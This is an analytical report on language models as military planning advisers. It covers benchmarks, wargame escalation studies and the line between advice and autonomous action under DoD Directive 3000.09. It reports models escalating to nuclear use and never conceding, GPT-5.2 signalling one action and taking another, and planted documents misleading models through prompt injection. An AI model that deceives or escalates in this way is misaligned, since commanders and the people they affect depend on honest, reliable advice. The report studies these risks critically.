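An older Army project is more informative about the quality of the models' advice. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) described a system from the Army Research Laboratory that gave a language model the mission, as text and images, along with excerpts from military doctrine. The model proposed courses of action within seconds and revised them in response to a commander's comments. Goecks tested the plans in a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II, against a human expert and programs that had learned the game by trial and error.

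Testing a model's military plans in a game such as StarCraft gives a clear result, because a plan either works under the game's rules or doesn't. But the rules leave out most of what makes real plans fail, such as out-of-date port surveys or an allied government refusing permission to land.

Researchers have since tried grading the written work itself. *MA-Bench* (October 2026) tests mission analysis, which a staff does before it drafts any plan. Twenty models each received a packet of planning documents and wrote a brief, which a calibrated judge scored against a rubric from experts. The benchmark also counts critical and detrimental errors separately from the overall score. This is sensible, because a brief that finds 19 of 20 implied tasks would score well even if the missing task was clearing mines. But the score covers only what the experts thought to include in the rubric, and it cannot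 show that the resulting operation would have worked.

*WARBENCH* (March 2026) compared nine leading models on military decisions. Closed models, which only their developers can run or license, systematically beat open ones, which anyone can download. That favours the department, which has mostly turned to closed models for its classified networks. The benchmark also found that the constraints of real deployment "severely compromised" basic tactical decisions. A model's score in a developer's data centre may therefore be a poor guide to the performance of the version that a headquarters can run.

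### Models in a simulated crisis

Whether trucks will arrive on time is a factual question, but experts who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether to answer a blockade with force. Researchers who study models in crises therefore measure tendencies, such as how often a model chooses force and what changes its choice. A tendency is not an error in itself, but it becomes dangerous when the commander doesn't know about it or when it shifts with details that should not matter.

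In the first widely cited study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues told five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as decision-makers for rival nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five showed statistically significant initial escalation, which was sometimes sudden, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear or violent outliers were rare, though most of the models produced some.

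Even in neutral scenarios, only GPT-4 did much to de-escalate, whereas people in similar wargames tend to be cautious. Rivera and colleagues suggested, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the models had learned from a scholarly literature that covers how nations escalate much more than how they stop.

In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models directly with national security experts by having both play the same US–China crisis. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and poor at allowing for differences between opponents. Later work has mostly confirmed the sensitivity to framing. Aggression varies so much by model and setting that it no longer seems useful to ask whether models are aggressive in general.

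#### The same crisis with the names changed

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They replaced "Actor A" and "Actor B" in the scenarios with different pairs of countries, which gave 66,473 questions. In one scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty unequal and void, and has an interest in the disputed area's natural resources. It can accept the border or quickly move troops in. The two actors might be China and Russia, or the United States and Mexico.

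The models differed significantly only on escalation. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more restrained. Recommendations also varied by country. When given two options, three of the seven models recommended force more than half the time for the United States and Britain, but none did for China, Russia or India. Because some scenarios suit only some countries, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the scenarios shared by all five, and the results were largely the same.

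This bias could be especially harmful in a planning tool that uses one model for both sides of a wargame. The model might suggest overly forceful plans for the American side and overly mild replies for the Chinese side, which would make the American plan look better than it is. The benchmark does not show that this happens, because it tested models' recommendations to a country, not their predictions of what that country would do. Planners could easily check by swapping the countries' names and running the game again.

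The list of options also changed the advice. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to recommend force when it had two choices, but when the researchers added a threat of force as a third, it mostly chose the threat. In questions about intervention, all seven models chose the strongest response less often once they had a middle option. Whoever writes the options therefore has a lot of influence over what the model recommends.

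Jensen and colleagues treat the results as a way to find risks and do not claim that any answer was right. They advise against using unmodified commercial models for high-stakes decisions without testing them for the particular job. Four of the seven researchers worked for Scale AI, which won the Thunderforge contract in the month the paper appeared. The company presumably knows about the problem but has not published a comparable test of Thunderforge.

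#### Nuclear crises

Payne studied how models behave when a crisis runs for many turns and each side can build a reputation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as descriptions without numbers.

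In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon aimed at military forces. In 16, at least one side threatened the other's cities or went further. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, which Gemini chose deliberately in one. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action both times.

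Eight of the 30 options were conciliatory, starting with a purely symbolic gesture, but no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to where they had started, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between settings. In the six games without a deadline, it was restrained, using a nuclear weapon in only one and winning none. In the eight games with a deadline, it used a nuclear weapon in every game and won six. It would have passed as cautious in a safety evaluation that used only scenarios without a deadline.

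### From the simulation to a war

Several features of Payne's game encouraged the models to escalate. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won the game. Escalation wore down a side's forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would make allies defect. Another described an imminent nuclear attack and told the model that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini launched everything by the fourth turn in this scenario. Escalation under such instructions is evidence of obedience, or of a willingness to play the game as written, at least as much as of a desire for violence.

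Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently when given the same texts, so the texts cannot have determined the outcome. Each model also played both sides and behaved consistently on each. This is a good answer for the differences between the models, but a much weaker one for what they had in common. None of the three made any concessions, and the scoring and scenarios pushed all of them away from conceding. No people played the same game, so nobody knows how many concessions a human would have made under those rules.

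The deadline result has a similar problem, which Payne acknowledges. The stories differed between scenarios with and without deadlines, and two of the scenarios with deadlines threatened the player with destruction or the overthrow of its government. GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the stakes as much as to the deadline. A clean test would run the same story with and without a deadline and change nothing else.

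Critics can also object that nothing real was at stake. This seriously limits games with human players, because fear shaped how leaders behaved in 1962 and a seminar room can't reproduce it. It matters less for a language model, which would receive both real and invented crises as text. The model might still recognise a scenario about "Premier Beta" as a game and play to win, so researchers should make their texts look more like real staff traffic.

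Every model in these studies has since had a successor, and Jensen and colleagues tested theirs in December 2024. The older results are still useful for checking whether a model family behaves consistently, but they are discouraging. GPT-4 stood out for its restraint in Rivera's study, as did GPT-4o in the 2025 benchmark, and GPT-5.2 was also restrained in Payne's games until it faced a deadline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the most restrained models in the 2025 benchmark, but Claude Sonnet 4 made strategic nuclear threats in 64 percent of its games with Payne. A buyer who chose a peaceful model based on one study would have been wrong in the next. Newer tests such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which also covers proliferation and arms control, will help only if researchers repeat them with each new model.

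The last and most important objection is that the models in Payne's and Rivera's simulations acted as leaders, while the department describes its own models as advisers, and US policy keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons with people. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting a language model make nuclear decisions, but worries about targeting, assessments of escalation and messages to an opponent in a crisis. A person who could refuse would surely have stopped some of the 20 nuclear uses. But an adviser that never includes a concession among the options still influences the person choosing. How much protection that person provides is a separate question with its own evidence.

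*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* goes further and holds that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. That is true, but no method can verify this about a general either. These studies cannot predict how often a model would recommend force in a real crisis, but they show that its recommendation can change with a deadline, a country's name or the number of options. A staff that asks only once, with one wording, won't see these changes.

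### Asking the same question again

Models do not always answer the same question correctly each time, even when it has a clear right answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same skill with different details. The researchers asked each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times.

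| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The researchers kept only questions that had already made some model fail, so these error rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary work. People answered the original question in each family correctly about 91 percent of the time. The researchers didn't ask them a second time, but if their errors were independent, a person would get four such questions right only about 68 percent of the time.

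On average, about half of the shortfall from perfect consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right on only some tries. Asking the same question again exposes the intermittent errors but not the repeated ones. Rewording the question can help with both, since a model that failed one of the four versions of a question usually got the other three right every time.

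Checking one model's advice against a second model is less reliable than it sounds, because different companies' models tended to fail on the same question. In one case, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant of a question wrong. Having eight suppliers for its classified networks protects the department in a dispute with any one of them, but it will not provide eight independent opinions.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, mainly from misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. The models often had trouble with partly hidden objects. Language models are therefore least reliable at tasks such as counting launchers under trees, which an intelligence officer might ask them to do. The test did not cover Maven's specialised image models, which may do better.

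When Kelly and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Carbon less room to reason before answering, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5 percent to 55.1 percent. Smaller models did badly throughout. Computers for classified work are in short supply, and if headquarters must ration computing power, a staff may get a less reliable version of a model than the one its good reputation is based on.

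No public test applies this method to military plans. A tester could easily give a model the same mission twenty times, with the paragraphs in a different order each time, and count how often it recommends the same course of action. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which small wording changes that kept the same meaning led to inconsistent recommendations in wargames. But that work predates today's models, which may well do better.

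### Missing facts and false ones

Of the properties of good advice, honesty about gaps has the least evidence behind it. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether Anthropic's models are better at recognising when they might be wrong or simply hedge more often.

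In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise in the question. A planning model could fail in the same way by proposing a textbook river crossing and overlooking an intelligence report of enemy artillery on the far bank.

An enemy will also supply false information on purpose. In Payne's games, the models could announce one action and take another. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly signalled stronger action than it took for 18 turns. On the next turn, facing the deadline, it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had noted its habit of bluffing and predicted a conventional attack. In another game, Claude was close to victory, took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost to a nuclear threat. Payne leaves open whether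 GPT-5.2 planned any of this. Human intelligence services have made the same mistake about real armies, but a staff should not expect the models to see through a patient deception.

Forged documents could also mislead a model. A captured or planted report could contain a false tank count or an instruction to ignore a certain airfield, which the model might follow because it receives its instructions and the documents it searches as one stream of text. Developers train models to resist such planted instructions, known to security researchers as prompt injection, but that training does not protect against a false tank count, which looks like any other number. The published accounts of DASH describe no run in which anyone tampered with the briefing documents, and no public result shows how often tampering would mislead the models in Maven or on GenAI.mil.

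The department has also not published any record of how the advice turned out in real operations. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in Iran does not show how often a language model's suggestions were right, wrong or ignored. Some of that information must stay secret, but an overall error rate from a finished campaign would reveal little sensitive information.

The department could use DASH to answer several of these questions without a war, because it already has battle managers, competing tools, a scripted enemy and software that measures each run. The organisers could change one entry in the 20 pages of briefing documents, such as a missile's range, leave the correct figure elsewhere in the packet, and count how many tools and how many users detect the error.

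## Where advice ends and autonomous action begins

An unsound plan does damage only when a person or a program acts on it. Calling the software "decision support" does not make clear which of them will act.

Use of a model is advisory if it has no outside effect until a person who is able to refuse has chosen that effect. An outside effect is a change beyond the software's own workings, such as a drone turning, a truck leaving a depot, or a user losing access to a network. A system acts autonomously when it takes a step that has an outside effect and no person has chosen that particular step. An agent that searches ten databases and drafts an order has taken dozens of steps without asking anyone, but its use is still advisory until the order goes out.

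Delegated and supervised action lie between advice and full autonomy, where a person's only decision is to switch the system on. In delegated action, a person sets bounds beforehand, such as an area, a time limit or a budget, and the system chooses its own steps within them. In supervised action, the system chooses and takes steps while a person watches and can stop it. Both are autonomous under the definition above, because no person chooses the individual steps.

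| Stage | Who picks the particular step | What a person still controls | If nobody responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory use | A person | Each step | Nothing happens |
| Delegated action | The system | The bounds | The system carries on until it reaches a bound |
| Supervised action | The system | A chance to stop it | The step goes ahead |
| Full autonomy | The system | Whether to switch it on | The step goes ahead |

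A commander can combine delegation with supervision by giving an agent tight bounds and assigning someone to watch it.

### Three tests

In a real headquarters somebody has clicked on something at nearly every stage, so almost any system can pass for advisory. Three questions help to sort them:

- Selection: who selected this particular step?
- Refusal: could that person have refused, with the time and information to do so?
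- Silence: what happens if nobody responds?

An agent selects an action when it chooses the particular action, even if a person set the rule it follows. Suppose a colonel tells an agent to resupply any battalion with less than three days' fuel, and the agent then sends six trucks to one battalion at two in the morning. The agent selected that delivery, because the colonel chose only the rule.

Refusal is the hardest of the three to judge from the outside. It depends on how many requests the officer is handling, what the screen shows, and how superiors reacted to the last refusal. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, asks what standard a commander must meet when the whole decision loop takes under 90 seconds and AI has written the recommendation. Published Australian doctrine does not yet set that standard.

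The silence test is cruder, but an engineer can apply it by reading the software's settings. Suppose a recommended strike appears with a thirty-second timer. If the officer doesn't respond in time, one configuration lets the recommendation lapse and another sends the order to the launcher. The officer sees the same screen in both, but only the first is advisory. The two produce different results when the officer is overloaded, asleep or cut off by jamming.

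American doctrine may recently have moved from requiring human approval before a strike, as the 2018 joint manual did, to supervised action. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, which draws on a Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026, describes new targeting doctrine under which people monitor strikes that AI initiates and may have only seconds to veto them. But it also describes the commander as supervising "target recommendations", which could mean that a person must still approve each strike. The military has not released the text. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the joint publication changed, since the Air Force's targeting doctrine now incorporates the updates. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, so the secondhand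 account needs stronger support before anyone relies on it.

### "In the loop", "on the loop" and the directive

Most public debate uses different terms. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without that person's approval, "on the loop" if the system acts while the person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" otherwise. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the match between "in the loop" and semi-autonomous a rough one. The directive never uses the word "loop", and the phrases don't fit its categories in several places.

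The glossary of DoD Directive 3000.09 treats operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. A weapon with a person "on the loop" is therefore autonomous under US policy, however closely that person watches it. A ban on autonomous weapons, as the directive defines them, would cover supervised systems that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

"In the loop" also suggests continuing control, which a semi-autonomous weapon need not give. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which the operator may be unable to call back after picking the target. It also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch, for which the directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. By contrast, the operator of a supervised gun can stop it firing but does not pick the incoming missiles it fires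 at.

Another difficulty is that the definition depends on what people intend. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected, even if it is capable of more. Tan's example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack. The drone is thus reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon, although its capabilities could make it an autonomous one.

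Outsiders can't tell from a weapon's hardware whether it was operating autonomously. After a 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya, some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating forces without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone was fully autonomous. Even if the analysts and the manufacturer agreed on what the drone can do, they could still disagree about how it was used.

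The "loop" terms fit delegated action worst. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, looks for enemy radars and attacks them. A person chooses where and when to send it and what kind of target it seeks, but not which radar it hits. Under the directive, a specific type of target is not a "specific target group", so the Harpy is arguably autonomous. That classification seems right, but calling the person "out of the loop" doesn't distinguish a drone that searches one valley for twenty minutes from one that searches half a country for a day.

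The directive has no separate category for advisory software, though it mentions some of the functions such software performs. For example, a semi-autonomous weapon may cue potential targets to an operator or rank the targets already selected. The directive covers these functions when they are part of a weapon, but not when a standalone planning program performs them.

### Six hard cases

#### The missing dissent

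Suppose forty intelligence reports describe a building as a barracks, and a forty-first reports that families moved in on Tuesday. A model summarises all of them for a commander in one paragraph but leaves out the families, and the commander orders a strike.

The commander selected the strike, and it would not have happened without the order, so the use passes the selection and silence tests. It fails half of the refusal test, because the commander had time to refuse but lacked the one fact that would have been a reason to. The use is still best described as advisory, because if every damaging omission counted as autonomous action, so would an omission in a summary written by a tired captain, and the term would no longer distinguish action from advice. The fault lies in the advice, and a staff could reduce it by having the software list reports that contradict the summary and requiring somebody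 to read them.

#### The batch

An officer might receive a ranked list of forty targets and approve them all with one click. Whether the officer selected each target depends on what they reviewed before clicking. An officer who opened every file selected all forty. One who looked at only the top five, and accepted the rest because the software gave them high scores, approved a rule and delegated the selection of those remaining targets to the software, regardless of what the approval log shows.

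The directive doesn't resolve the question. It defines target selection as identifying a target or specific group of targets for engagement, but sets no minimum time or attention for doing so. It does limit what counts as a group, giving as examples a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. Forty unrelated buildings don't resemble any of these, so an operator would presumably have to select each building for the weapon to count as semi-autonomous.

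The first day of the war with Iran involved 1,000 targets, a figure that Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) also gives. One officer approving them one after another for 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten officers dividing the work would have had over 14 minutes per target. These figures probably understate the time available, because staffs had very likely prepared many of those targets before the war. Staffs can't do the same for targets that appear during the fighting.

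#### The surveillance drone

Suppose an AI agent detects a new radar signal and sends a drone to investigate. No person chose the flight, and the drone goes if nobody responds. If a commander has authorized the agent to redirect any drone in a given sector that has enough fuel, the commander has delegated the choice. With neither such limits nor a supervisor, the agent is acting with full autonomy. Directive 3000.09 does not apply in either case because the drone is unarmed.

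Most such flights do little harm, and a human operator can turn the drone round again. The exceptions include flights that take a drone away from watching the road ahead of a patrol, or that send it across a border. The new course also determines what the commander will see an hour later, so an autonomous flight can shape a decision on which the AI is only supposed to advise. The three tests identify who made a choice, but a sensible rule would also need to account for how much the choice matters.

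#### The supply order

Commercial software has reordered stock automatically for decades, so an agent that orders spare tyres within a budget should not cause alarm. In wartime, the same permission can affect combat operations. Suppose an agent finds that one battalion is short of fuel and sends it the trucks that another battalion needs for an attack at dawn. The agent has not made a military decision in the ordinary sense, but the attack can no longer start on time.

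The order is delegated action, and whether it is acceptable depends on how well the bounds fit the situation. A spending limit would not have helped here because moving fuel between battalions may cost almost nothing. A better bound would require approval for any transfer that leaves a unit with less fuel than its current plan needs. The staff would also have to keep the agent's copy of that plan up to date.

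#### The cyber agent

Suppose someone uses a stolen password at three in the morning to copy files from a military network. A defensive AI agent cuts off the account in two seconds. An analyst might have needed ten minutes, and by then the files would have been copied.

No person chose the step, and waiting for someone to choose it would have defeated its purpose, so making the agent advisory would make it worse. The choice is which actions it may take without asking. For example, it might be free to disconnect an office worker's account but have to ask before disconnecting an air-defence radar, since an enemy could otherwise provoke it into doing so. The directive excludes cyber capabilities but applies similar reasoning to weapons. It exempts supervised systems from a senior review if they defend bases or crewed ships against attacks that are too urgent or too numerous to handle otherwise.

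#### The scattered tanks

Tan's own hard case involves an actual weapon. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to take cover. The question is whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one.

At launch, the commander had selected a "particular formation of enemy tanks", one of the directive's examples of a specific target group. Tan thinks that searching for individual tanks afterwards, even within a fixed area, would arguably break the link to that human choice, and that it would be unclear how to hold the commander responsible for an unlawful attack.

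The directive answers this more fully than Just Security suggests. Weapons must complete an engagement within a time, area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. If the commander meant to attack only the tanks in that formation, the drones must be able to tell them from other tanks nearby. A camera that recognises a model of tank usually can't do this. The swarm would then be attacking a type of target, which the directive expressly says is not a specific target group.

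The commander could have given a looser order, to attack any enemy tank within five kilometres during the next hour. The swarm could then continue without breaching the commander's intent, but it would be an autonomous weapon and would need approval as one. Jamming makes the choice between the two orders difficult, because a semi-autonomous swarm that lost its link could not request input and would have to abandon the attack just when the brigade most wanted it to continue.

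### The case for leaving decision support alone

Four of the six cases involve no weapon that the directive would cover on the agent's account. Many people think this is as it should be, because software that only advises doesn't need rules designed for weapons. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Weapons need special rules on autonomy because a weapon might kill somebody whom no person decided to kill.
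2. Decision-support software produces text, lists and maps, which can't kill anyone by themselves.
3. Before that output leads to the use of force, a person with the authority to refuse has to approve it.
4. A person who approves a strike has decided on it, and is as responsible for it as if human staff had written the recommendation.
5. Every use of force therefore still has a human decision behind it, and weapons-style rules for the software would add delay without adding protection.

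Few people would dispute the purpose of the weapons rules or that text alone is harmless. The claim that a person always approves depends on how the department sets up its software. Admiral Cooper's assurance supports that claim for strikes, but the department could change the settings without renaming the software.

The weakest step is inferring that a commander who approves a plan has decided the outcome. Suppose forty plans are feasible, the software shows three of them, and the commander always picks the one with the fewest expected civilian deaths. If the software shows one reasonable plan and two terrible ones, it has determined the choice. The commander was free to refuse all three, but a plan that wasn't shown might have spared more people. The models in Payne's nuclear games never chose a concession, which suggests that a model might leave concessions out of the plans it shows. Global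 Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that in Iran AI did not replace human operators but "redefined how human judgment functions", which fairly describes this commander's situation.

Defenders of the argument reply that human staffs also influence decisions by choosing what to present. A colonel who wants a particular plan can present it beside two that nobody would accept, and every summary leaves something out. Commanders have always depended on subordinates for information, they argue, and nobody proposes regulating staff briefings as weapons.

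Filtering information is not in itself a kind of autonomous action. But Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, gives one reason to treat software differently from human planners. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. Clark considers it almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a decision.

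Software can record which reports a model retrieved and which of them its summary cites. A reviewer could therefore find in minutes that the summary omitted the report about the families, even though nobody can fully trace why the model dropped it. A colonel working from memory leaves no such record, so the black-box objection is overstated for this purpose.

When several people plan an operation, they can correct one another. For example, a logistics officer who thinks the colonel's briefing is wrong can tell the commander. Ten agents built on one model are much less likely to disagree usefully, and even models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions. A model's blind spot may also affect every headquarters that uses it, while a colonel's affects only one.

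So the argument is a reason not to copy the weapons rules, but it doesn't justify having no rules. Senior officials can't review every update to a program that summarises reports, and the House Armed Services Committee wants new models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Lighter measures would address the actual problem better. Software could save the options it rejected and the reports it left out, and testers could plant a dissenting report and see whether it reaches the commander. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends placing data and evaluation teams in the combatant commands to help them develop and deploy decision-support systems. Those teams could run these tests on the versions that staffs actually use.

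Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission and target planning needs legislative oversight "at a minimum". He worries that Congress may then be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. That is a reason to write rules about record-keeping and testing, which stay useful when models get better, and to be wary of fixed lists of forbidden tasks.

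### Agentic warfare

Scale AI, the lead contractor on Thunderforge, calls the next stage "agentic warfare". Besides collecting and correlating information, AI systems would use it to "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". Agents would work beside people at every level of command and propose courses of action as the situation changed. Tan finds it unclear where this would fall in the directive's categories. One difficulty is that the phrase groups planning and testing, which can be purely advisory, with execution, which goes beyond advice if the agents do it themselves.

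Clark says the department's use of AI in the war with Iran already went beyond assembling data and included heavy use in strike planning. By this account, planners no longer ask software only how to destroy a given object. They ask it what to attack and with what, and then have it build the sequence of steps. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's assurance that specialists drew up the target lists independently of AI. Clark was describing practice from outside the department, and neither account comes with a public record that would show which is right.

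A definition centred on the weapon can miss autonomy in the software that helps select its targets. Suppose a planning program finds an enemy launcher, puts it at the top of the target list, matches it to an ordinary guided missile and fills in the coordinates, and a lieutenant presses "approve" four seconds later. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. But the program did nearly all the work of selection, and the directive does not cover the program if it does not count as part of the weapon.

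Now suppose the commander removes the lieutenant and lets the program send the missile the coordinates of any launcher it finds in a certain area. The missile has not changed, but together with the program it can now select and engage targets without further human intervention, which is how the directive defines an autonomous weapon system. The directive therefore probably covers this arrangement, though a lawyer would still have to show that the program and the missile form one "weapon system", a term the directive leaves to the department's dictionary of military terms. It is much less clear whether the directive covers the program when the lieutenant gives a four-second approval, even though both arrangements could produce the same strikes.

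The department is working towards closer links of this kind. In the March memo that gave Maven its regular place in the budget, Deputy Secretary Feinberg put AI-enabled decision-making at the centre of efforts to connect sensors and "shooters", according to Bloomberg Government. Each new connection removes a step where somebody used to retype a coordinate. Retyping is slow and causes errors, but it also gives a person a chance to notice a problem with the target, such as that it is a school.

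A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would begin to address the gap by having the department write policy for AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The draft lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and recommendations to engage. The department would sort systems by factors such as autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of a mistake, so a tool that summarises fuel reports could face lighter rules than one that ranks bombing targets.

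The draft, like the directive, depends on what a system is intended to do. This test could miss some relevant uses. GenAI.mil is a general office platform that nobody intended for choosing targets, but an officer could describe a situation to it in unclassified terms and ask what to do. The phrase "materially influence" is too broad, because weather forecasts and databases of port capacities also materially influence air strikes. The department itself would have to decide what to include within a year of the bill becoming law.

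The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, finished in June, would require ways for people to supervise systems and intervene, as well as records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially valuable for advisory software, because its failures often leave no trace if an officer catches them in time. The target selection records could also help an investigator check, after a batch approval, whether the software ranked a target on evidence the approver never opened.

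The directive may change first. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that on 5 June President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Tan wants the update to clarify how the categories apply to AI used before anyone aims a weapon. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text is still the public version.

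The same House document directs the department to report on Thunderforge by March 2027. The committee asks whether the software improves the speed and quality of planning, and whether agents that change simulated plans directly can find strategies that people miss. It does not ask how often planners rejected what the agents proposed. That number would be easy to collect, and a rejection rate close to zero would be a reason to check whether planners still had the time and information to reject a proposal.

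## What US policy and law require of human judgment

The main American rule on human judgment in the use of force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a policy rather than a statute. The department issued it in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, signed the current version on 25 January 2023. The directive binds the whole department, which can also rewrite it. Congress has so far mostly demanded information. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer on autonomous weapons, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report to them periodically on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

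The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Many people believe it does at least one of these, and the department sometimes encourages the mistake. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official described the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is true only in the loose sense that a person switches the weapon on. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention once switched on, and sets out how such a weapon can be approved. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, told reporters that the text did not prohibit any particular weapon system and was "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

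### What the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design through to use in combat, whether or not the force they apply is lethal. It includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
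- mines and unexploded ordnance
- any system that is not a weapon system.

Some of these exclusions make little difference. Unguided shells do not select targets, and separate policies govern mines, which do select targets without an operator. The cyberspace exclusion matters more. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's air-defence network could choose which computers to disable faster than anyone could follow, and the directive's reviews would not apply to it. Other rules on cyber operations would apply, but they are mostly secret.

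The last exclusion covers most planning and intelligence software and the data it uses. According to NOTUS, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran, reportedly because outdated data had labelled it a military facility. An operator who fires an ordinary guided missile at a wrongly labelled building has selected the target, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous. The directive requires tests of the missile, but not of the database unless the database is part of the weapon system.

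### What "appropriate" means

The directive's central requirement is that developers design weapons so that users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The military services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

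The directive's glossary defines 17 terms, including "operator", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". The Arms Control Association notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the whole directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any enemy tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour. The commander has judged that the valley holds few civilians, that an hour is short enough and that tanks are legitimate targets, but has not judged any particular tank, and one of them may have parked beside a clinic. A critic could cite the directive to argue that this is too little judgment, while an officer could cite it to argue that the order is normal.

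In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, the government responded to this criticism by arguing that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. According to the primer, human judgment can consist of broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

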